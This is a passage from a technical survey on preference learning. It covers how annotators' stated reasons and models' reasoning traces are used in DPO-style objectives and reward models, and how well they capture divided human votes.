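Some of this advantage probably comes from shorter answers. On Orca, DPO's responses were more than five times as long as rationale-DPO's, and the judge was asked which response was "more helpful, harmless, and concise". The reasons also favor brevity, since all three published examples of the general kind cite unnecessary detail as a fault in the losing response. Brevity may not explain the whole advantage, because rationale-DPO also had higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, and answered slightly more trivia questions correctly (35.7% against 34.9% after training on Orca). With another base model, Zephyr, general reasons still helped, but detailed ones only matched DPO.

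None of this tests disagreement. If a developer had reduced the carpet votes to a win for A, the language model would have written a reason for A, and the data would have included no reason for B. Generating reasons for both sides is easy enough. *PALMs* (2026) does so for the chosen and rejected answers, and two people rated how well 600 of these reasons fit the personas they were written for. But a reason that fits a persona may not be the reason any real person made that choice.

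### Reason tags for a robot's path

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, use reasons from people, but for robot navigation instead of text. A person watches two clips of a robot heading for a goal, picks the better one and ticks tags such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model has one output for the reward and another that predicts the tags of the preferred clip. Its loss is

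$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}}$ is the error in predicting the tags. The regulariser, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$, penalises large rewards and sudden changes in reward between one moment and the next. As in rationale-DPO, the reasons are a target and influence the reward only through shared weights.

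The researchers then trained the robot on a mixture of the task's own reward and the learned human reward. Three people compared the resulting paths without knowing which policy had produced them. The table shows how often they preferred each policy's paths, for two weights on the human reward.

| Reward model trained with | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 33.1% | 23.1% |
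| Preferences and reasons | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Preferences and regulariser | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Preferences, reasons and regulariser | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Training on reasons as well as preferences helped a lot, but the regulariser did at least as well without them, and adding reasons to it brought no further gain. The reward model had only about 315 comparisons to learn from, so it could easily overfit. Predicting the tags may have helped mainly by limiting overfitting, in which case a developer could get the same benefit without collecting reasons.

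The robots' success rates are less clear. At the lower weight, combining the reasons with the regulariser gave the highest rate (78.3%, compared with 75.0% for the regulariser alone). At the higher weight, the regulariser alone did better, with 81.7% against 73.3% for the combination. The dataset stores a single verdict for each comparison, so here too the reasons can't explain a divided vote.

### One annotator's explanation against another's

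Cross-Annotator Preference Optimization (CAPO) uses disagreement between people. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) train a model to imitate a particular annotator, including how that person explains a label. They use two datasets, each with the same four annotators throughout. In VariErr, a natural language inference dataset, annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In R2, they rate how closely two texts match in meaning, from −5 to 5.

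The researchers first checked whether annotators explain themselves in recognisable ways. They converted each label and explanation into a vector, removed the part that reflected the sentences being judged, and trained a classifier to identify the annotator. The classifier was right 57.3% of the time when given one annotation from VariErr, compared with 25% by chance, and 96.4% of the time when given the average of 50 annotations by one person. A single explanation mostly reflects the item, and the person's habits become clear only over many items.

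CAPO begins by fine-tuning a separate copy of the model on each annotator's work. It then applies the DPO loss to pairs of annotations for the same item, with annotator $a$'s label and explanation as the winner and annotator $b$'s as the loser:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(v_a, t_a) - \hat r(v_b, t_b)\big).$$

The method treats the losing annotation as less typical of annotator $a$, not as wrong. To make the model learn from the explanations, the researchers paired annotations only if they had the same label (on VariErr) or scores at most one point apart (on R2).

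The table compares CAPO with the fine-tuned models it started from. For the last two columns, a language model received each output alongside the item's four human annotations and predicted which annotator the output resembled.

| Dataset and model | Correct label or score, fine-tuned | Correct label or score, CAPO | Recognised annotator, fine-tuned | Recognised annotator, CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
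| VariErr, Qwen3 | 63.8% | 62.7% | 30.0% | 32.8% |
| VariErr, Llama 3.2 | 51.2% | 51.2% | 28.2% | 29.7% |
| R2, Qwen3 | 45.0% | 45.5% | 51.2% | 56.0% |
| R2, Llama 3.2 | 45.0% | 46.0% | 51.2% | 53.0% |

CAPO makes the explanations somewhat more recognisable, and two people who rated 50 VariErr items also ranked it first. For the sentences "He's a bad lot" and "He's a dishonest person", one annotator pointed out that bad people can be honest or dishonest. CAPO reproduced this point, while the fine-tuned model generated an irrelevant explanation, that the man could also be good.

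But CAPO predicts the annotators' decisions no better than ordinary fine-tuning does. This isn't surprising for VariErr, where both annotations in each training pair have the same label. So learning how someone explains a judgement is different from learning to predict what they will prefer, which is what a developer dealing with divided votes mostly needs. CAPO also needs hundreds of annotations and a separate set of weights for each person. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from only four annotators per task and may not apply to larger groups.

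### When the reason reveals the verdict

The stated reason "I prefer A because it is clearer" includes the annotator's vote. A model that receives this sentence as input can predict the vote perfectly without using the prompt or either response. Researchers call this label leakage.

Leakage is common in human-written reasons. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), about half of annotators' summaries of their preferences gave no explanation. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), people judged that at least half of the crowd-written reasons for a set of commonsense questions gave away the answer. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) describes a language inference dataset in which the words annotators marked as evidence were enough to predict the label with nearly 100% accuracy, probably because the instructions for marking words differed by label and so the pattern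 of marks revealed it.

Removing the winner's name from a reason doesn't always hide the verdict. A model that can compare lengths can infer it from "It is shorter." "I looked at the length" avoids this, but all four annotators in the carpet example could have written it and still split 50/50. A reason is useful as an input only if it describes what the annotator wanted, and it should come from somewhere other than the vote being predicted.

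Leakage, where a stated reason reveals the annotator's verdict, matters when the reason is an input to the model. The model can then score perfectly in testing by reading the verdict from the reason, without learning to compare the responses, and it fails in use because nobody has written a reason yet. Leakage is not a problem when the model is trained to predict the reason, since it already receives the verdict as input, although a reason like "A is better" adds no useful training signal.

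This undermines the theory behind rationale-DPO. Just and colleagues prove a bound on how well a model generalises when it predicts the verdict from the prompt, the responses and the reason. The bound is tightest when the verdict almost completely determines the reason. Reasons that only restate the verdict, such as "the first response is better", meet that condition perfectly. The theorem also doesn't explain rationale-DPO's experimental gains, because it concerns a model that receives the reason as input, whereas the rationale-DPO loss uses the reason as a target.

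A hidden-variable method can tolerate leakage in its training data, because the finished model has to write the reason itself before it knows the verdict. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, train a judge of generated images this way. Adding up all possible reasons is impossible, so they maximise a lower bound instead:

$$\log P(v \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim q}\big[\log P(v \mid x, t)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(t \mid x, v)\,\|\,P(t \mid x)\big).$$

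$q$ is a larger "teacher" model that is given the image people preferred and writes a reason for the preference. The first term is high if the reason makes the verdict probable, and the second penalises reasons that the judge would be unlikely to produce without being given the verdict. For the carpet votes, the first term is 0 and the penalty is $\log 2$, so the bound correctly equals the log-probability of one outcome of a fair coin toss.

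To raise the first term, the researchers ask the teacher to recover the verdict from the reason alone and keep only the reasons from which it succeeds, about 72%. This filter removes reasons that contradict the vote, but not those that leak it by naming the winner. The teacher's required format includes a winner for each criterion. The resulting judge matched human preferences on 80.1% of image edits in one benchmark, compared with 62.8% for a judge that copied the teacher without this procedure. But the copying judge also had no access to the human votes, so the gain may come more from the votes than from the reasons.

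*RORA* (2024) offers a better check on the quality of a reason. It finds the words that give away the label, creates altered versions of the text, and trains an evaluator that can't rely on those words. Reasons that don't leak the label can still be useful. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* also tested statements of background knowledge written to avoid revealing the answer, and these improved predictions.

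### Reasons invented after the choice

The reason an annotator gives may also not be the real reason for their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an old psychology experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences in quality that did not exist.

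Wu tested whether preference annotators would justify choices they hadn't made. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot responses and then justified their choices on a separate page. In 200 cases, the page secretly swapped in the response they had rejected. They failed to notice 91% of the time and often praised the response they had turned down. One participant chose the better answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then justified the other one as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

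The pairs came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and the participants agreed with its labels only 56.1% of the time, so many of the choices were probably close. Some justifications also fit the original choice, which suggests that participants partly remembered it. The experiment shows that a fluent, specific reason is weak evidence of a real preference, but not that annotators invent all their reasons or would miss a swap when they felt strongly.

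This weakens the case that the carpet votes reflect two tastes. An annotator who has no preference, picks A at random and must give a reason will probably write that A is thorough, so random votes would produce the same reasons as two camps. Asking the same people again after a delay would help distinguish these cases, as would checking whether someone who praises brevity here also picks short answers elsewhere.

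### Human reasons and divided votes

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a judge model on reasons that people wrote about chatbot responses, which few other studies have done. They break the reasons in HelpSteer3 into separate points and reward the model for making the same points as the annotator and reaching the same verdict. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 82.9% on two benchmarks, compared with 76.8% when only the verdict was rewarded. Rewarding only the reasons failed, because the model's verdicts stopped following from its own arguments.

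However, HelpSteer3 has few pairs on which annotators disagreed, and the second test set has none. Three people annotated each of 350 pieces of creative writing, and the researchers kept only the 207 on which the annotators agreed, excluding the 143 that would have been useful for studying disagreement.

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) keep several people's reasons for each pair. They collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on messages in which an AI agent might disclose private information. Four language models then judged 60 of these messages, and the researchers compared the verdicts with their own careful labels. Agreement on whether a message disclosed something private (Cohen's κ) averaged 0.45 without annotations, 0.54 with annotations of the other message in the pair, and 0.59 with annotations of both messages.

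The rise to 0.54 can't come from copying the verdict, so the annotations must contain something that carries over to new messages. Part of the further rise to 0.59 may be leakage. But the judges saw people's labels along with their reasons, so it is impossible to tell how much the reasons contributed. The comparison also treats each message as having one correct label and has no separate result for messages on which annotators disagreed.

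Research on natural language inference has come closer to testing the use of annotators' reasons when they disagree on a label. *Seeing the Big through the Small* (2024) gives a language model a few human explanations and asks it to estimate how a large group would split over a label. A follow-up, *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024), finds that model-written explanations work about as well as human ones. This is convenient for developers, but it also suggests that the benefit comes from listing the possible arguments rather than from knowing what particular people thought.

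No published study appears to have trained a preference model on the reasons people gave for opposite votes on the same responses, then tested it on other people's votes. Data for such a study exist: MultiPref includes annotators' justifications, and the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), has explanations for 44% of its 233,319 comparisons and at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts. A developer could train a model on some annotators' votes and reasons for these prompts, then use it to predict how the remaining annotators voted. The baseline would be the same model trained on votes alone, and training another version on shuffled reasons would show whether the content of the reasons matters.

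## Machine reasoning traces in preference objectives

Many language models now write a reasoning trace before they answer. Unlike an annotator's stated reason, the trace isn't part of the preference data, and a model may write a different one each time it runs. The model in training may write a trace before its answer, and the model that judges the answers may write one before its verdict.

### Preferences over answers, training on traces

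Let $t$ be the trace and $y$ the final answer. Many traces can lead to the same answer, so the probability of the answer is a sum over all of them:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_t \pi(t\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,t).$$

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, argue that if a preference concerns only the answers, the DPO loss should use the probability of each answer summed over all reasoning traces. They call this the marginal loss, and its formula is otherwise that of ordinary DPO.

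Nobody can add up every possible trace, so developers use the single trace that the model happened to write with each answer. This gives the trace-based loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(t_w,y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t_w,y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(t_l,y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t_l,y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The change in one trace's probability can be a poor guide to the change in an answer's total probability, which is summed over every trace that reaches it. Suppose the reference model reaches answer A through only two traces, one with probability 30% and the other 10%, and training changes these figures to 20% and 40%. A's total probability rises from 40% to 60%, a factor of 1.5, but an estimate based on the first trace alone would show a fall of a third, and one based on the second alone would show a fourfold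 increase.

At the first training step, when the policy still equals the reference model, these errors cancel out on average, so the gradient is noisy but unbiased. Later, the policy's traces drift from the recorded ones, and the gradient becomes biased as well as noisy.

Zhu and colleagues reduce the noise by mixing in a second loss. They turn reasoning off by giving the model an empty trace, collect another set of answer pairs this way, and compute the ordinary DPO loss $\mathcal{L}_e$ on them. The combined objective, bias-variance optimised preference optimisation (BVPO), is

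$$\mathcal{L}_c = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_t + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_e.$$

The empty-trace gradient has no noise from sampled traces, but it may point in the wrong direction because it leaves out the model's reasoning. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the variance due to trace sampling falls to a quarter. This alone is a weak argument for the method, since halving the trace-based gradient would do the same. Zhu and colleagues also prove that the best $\alpha$ gives a gradient at least as close to the marginal one, in mean squared error, as either loss alone. But the formula for the best $\alpha$ requires the bias of both gradients relative to the marginal gradient, which nobody can compute, so developers have to tune $\alpha$.

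The BVPO experiments used three reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. The second column shows how many times larger the variance of a response's log-probability is with reasoning on than with it off. The remaining columns show win rates with reasoning on for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended prompts.

| Model | Variance ratio | Before preference training | DPO | BVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
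| R1-Qwen-7B | 10.17 | 16.3% | 19.1% | 24.2% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 3.68 | 4.4% | 5.1% | 8.7% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 1.23 | 65.4% | 68.7% | 71.5% |

BVPO's advantage over DPO is largest where traces add the most variance, as the theory predicts, but the comparison covers only three models. BVPO also learns from a second set of pairs, which could explain part of this advantage. The models kept their ability to reason, with average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rising by 1.4 to 4.0 points, compared with 0.5 to 3.1 for DPO.

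Training on whole responses may teach the model little about the trace. *Reasoning Matters* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, finds that ordinary DPO on the trace and answer together behaves much like training on answers alone. The paper adds a loss that trains the model to give the preferred answer a higher probability after the preferred trace than after the rejected one.

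None of these losses was designed for divided votes. In the BVPO experiments, a reward model scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the preference pair. A developer could replace the winner with a soft label in any of these losses, but votes on answers wouldn't determine which traces the policy uses to reach them. A policy that always reaches answer A through the same trace has the same marginal loss as one that reaches A equally often through ten different traces.

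### Reward models that reason before scoring

A judge that writes a trace can compare the responses in words before it gives a verdict. *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trains such a judge by imitation. The judge's input includes a rubric that states the criteria, and its output is a trace, a score or choice, and a short explanation. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces for about 20,000 examples. The researchers discarded examples where the trace's verdict differed from the recorded label, then fine-tuned smaller models on the remaining 14,000 or so.

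An ablation on a 14-billion-parameter version removed one part at a time. Accuracy on the benchmark RM-Bench was 83.5% with all parts, 83.1% without the short explanations and 71.2% without the traces. The last figure overstates the value of the traces, because the same model scored 81.5% before any of this training. Fine-tuning on bare verdicts probably taught it to stop reasoning, and training with the distilled traces gained only 2 points over the original model.

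Keeping only the reasoning traces that agree with the label is a problem when annotators are divided. If three in four annotators prefer A and the label records only the majority, the filter removes every trace that favors B, even if exactly a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's traces favored B, in line with the votes.

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents LatentRM, which doesn't need traces from another model. It has two parts, which start as copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model. A trace writer reads the prompt and all the responses, drafts criteria, evaluates each response and gives it a written score out of 10. A reward model then reads all of this and outputs its own numerical score for each response.

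For a recorded verdict $v$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim P_\theta(t\mid x)}\big[\log P_\varphi(v\mid x,t)\big],$$

where $\theta$ are the weights of the trace writer and $\varphi$ those of the reward model. This is the lower bound that *RationalRewards* used, except that the trace writer takes the place of the teacher, so the KL term is zero. The teacher knew the verdict. Lee and colleagues avoid that because a model that knows the verdict may invent a justification for whatever the label happens to be.

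The reward model learns by ordinary gradient descent on its log-likelihood. The trace writer can't, because sampling words isn't differentiable, so its gradient comes from the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[\log P_\varphi(v\mid x,t)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\log P_\varphi(v\mid x,t)\;\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(t\mid x)\big].$$

The trace writer's reward is, in effect, the log-probability of the recorded verdict. It writes eight traces for each prompt, and training subtracts their average reward from the reward of each. If there were only two traces, and the reward model gave the recorded winner 90% after the first and 60% after the second, the rewards would be −0.11 and −0.51. Subtracting the average gives +0.20 and −0.20, so training makes the first trace more probable and the second less so.

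The table compares accuracy on two benchmarks that differ from the training data. PPE Correctness consists of problems with right answers.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only, no trace | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Trace with written scores | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Trace and numerical scores, trained on separate objectives | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | 82.8% | 72.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from giving a numerical reward model a trace as input. Training both parts on one objective adds 1.1 points on the first benchmark and 0.2 on the second, but each model was trained only once. When Lee and colleagues used the reward models to train policies, the policy trained with LatentRM beat the one trained with the separately trained version in 52.0% of about 1,000 comparisons, a difference that could be due to chance. LatentRM was also worse than the plain reward model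 at ranking safety examples from its own training distribution.

LatentRM's objective also favors traces that all lead to the same prediction, which matters when annotators disagree. Suppose annotators split evenly between the thorough and brief carpet-cleaning answers. Half of the traces support the thorough answer and give it a 90% chance, while the other half support the brief one and give the thorough answer 10%. The average prediction is 50%, which matches the vote, so the marginal loss, computed from that average, is 0.69, the lowest possible. But LatentRM's objective scores each trace separately, which gives a loss of 1.20. If every trace instead led to a prediction of 50%, the loss would be 0.69 by both measures. LatentRM could still learn a vote share through its numerical scores, as an ordinary reward model can, but not by generating different traces in support of each answer.

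### Sampling a judge many times

Running a reasoning judge repeatedly and counting its verdicts is like asking one annotator the same question many times. It measures how much the judge's verdicts vary between runs, so the resulting distribution doesn't show how much opinions differ between people.

In *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-use agents, rerunning a model judge on the same input changes 6% to 9% of its verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one judge's consistency over repeated trials was 86%, while agreement between different judges was 76%. Using several models therefore gives more variety than rerunning one, but not necessarily the variety found among people. The top judges in *OSReward* tended to make the same mistakes on the same hard cases, and a majority vote among three was only about a percentage point more accurate than the best single judge.

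A judge also becomes more certain once it has written a reasoning trace. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, the researchers had GPT-4o score responses one at a time and measured the spread of the probabilities it gave to the possible scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 after a brief explanation. These figures don't include differences between traces, since the researchers generated only one for each judgement. When they used the average score, judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons.

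Asking a language model to explain its judgement may lower its performance more on items that divide annotators. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each turn of a conversation and then asked a language model for a binary judgement. Asking for an explanation lowered its performance from 0.80 to 0.78 where three or four people had agreed, and from 0.755 to 0.72 where only two had. The difference between these drops is small and may not mean much.

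### Does reasoning help predict how people will split?

The most direct test is to have models predict how annotators split. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using preferences from HelpSteer2, hate speech labels and three kinds of emotion labels. They compared ordinary chat models with models from the DeepSeek-R1 family built on the same base models, at five sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters. They tested the chat models both with and without a request to reason first. The R1 models reason at length, a behavior that comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

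The researchers asked for the percentage of annotators who would give a certain label. The table shows the average gap between the predicted and true percentages on strongly divided items, where the minority made up a third to a half of annotators. A gap of 0.20 means the prediction was off by 20 percentage points.

| Labels | Chat model, no reasoning | Chat model, reasoning first | R1 model |
|---|---|---|---|
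| HelpSteer2 preferences | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

Reasoning helped the chat models on all five sets of labels, so reasoning itself doesn't explain why the R1 models do worse. Adding examples to the prompt removed most of this benefit. R1 models beat chat models in only 18% of the 50 comparisons on divided items, with and without examples. Forcing the R1 models to think longer rarely made a significant difference.

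All of these predictions are poor. On items chosen this way, a program that always answered 50% would never be off by more than 17 points, and every average error in the table is larger than that. Such a program would do badly on ordinary items, and the models weren't told that these items were divided. But the models were also poor at identifying divided items. On a random sample of HelpSteer2 preferences, the correlation between predicted and actual variance averaged 0.177 for chat models that reasoned first and 0.136 for R1 models.

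Ni and colleagues also tried counting a model's verdicts over ten samples per item. On divided items, asking for a percentage worked better than counting in 98% of 120 comparisons. But the sampling prompt asked for the label that most annotators would choose, so a model that does this well should give the majority's answer every time. The comparison therefore doesn't quite test whether a model's own verdicts vary like people's.

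The researchers then read 40 traces from cases where DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart had made very different predictions. In 85% of these cases, R1 focused on the annotation guidelines and reasoned as if everyone would apply them the same way, whereas the chat model discussed how people with different backgrounds might react. Training on problems with one right answer could plausibly lead R1 to reason this way, but the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

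*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu et al., 2026) compared seven reasoning models' answer probabilities before and after a reasoning trace, using questions about sentence pairs and short stories that 100 people had answered. Reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the distribution of human answers in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, usually by a small amount. On one of the three datasets, it also made five of the seven models less accurate at picking the most common human answer. One model's accuracy on that dataset fell from 68.8% to 64.4%, although its probabilities moved closer to the human distribution.

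They also gave each model the others' traces. On the same dataset, the choice of trace explained 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in distance from the human distribution, while the model reading the trace explained 83% of the variation in distance. So a trace largely determines which answer gets the highest probability, but the probabilities of the other answers depend mostly on the model. Almost any trace improved the distribution, but these percentages don't capture that effect because they only describe differences between traces.

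### Whether a trace gives the grounds of a verdict

The exchange of traces shows that a different trace can change a model's answer, but much of a trace's influence comes from its end. When Chen and colleagues cut off the last tenth of each trace, the share of variation in accuracy that traces explained fell from over 99% to 65%. They suggest this is because traces often end by stating the answer. A model might adopt that answer without relying on the argument before it.

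LatentRM's verdicts can contradict the conclusion in the trace. Its reward model often ranked responses correctly when the written scores had them in the wrong order. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses the evidence in the trace instead of copying the scores. That is plausible, but the model also receives the original responses and may be relying on them. Either way, someone who reads the written scores may be misled about the verdict.

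A language model's account of why another model preferred a response is even less reliable. In *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o named features that might explain why one response scored higher than another. The researchers tested each feature by adding it to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Both edits moved the score in the expected direction for only 35% to 38% of the features. If the edits had moved scores up or down at random, about 25% would have passed. Training an explainer on the results of such tests raised the rate to between 38% and 48%. Some features may have failed because the edits changed more than the intended feature.

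A developer can check a judge model's explanation of its verdict by editing the text and running the model again, but this can't show why a person preferred one response to another. The judge may correctly predict that an annotator chose response B and write that B is more concise, when the annotator chose B because response A contained an error.
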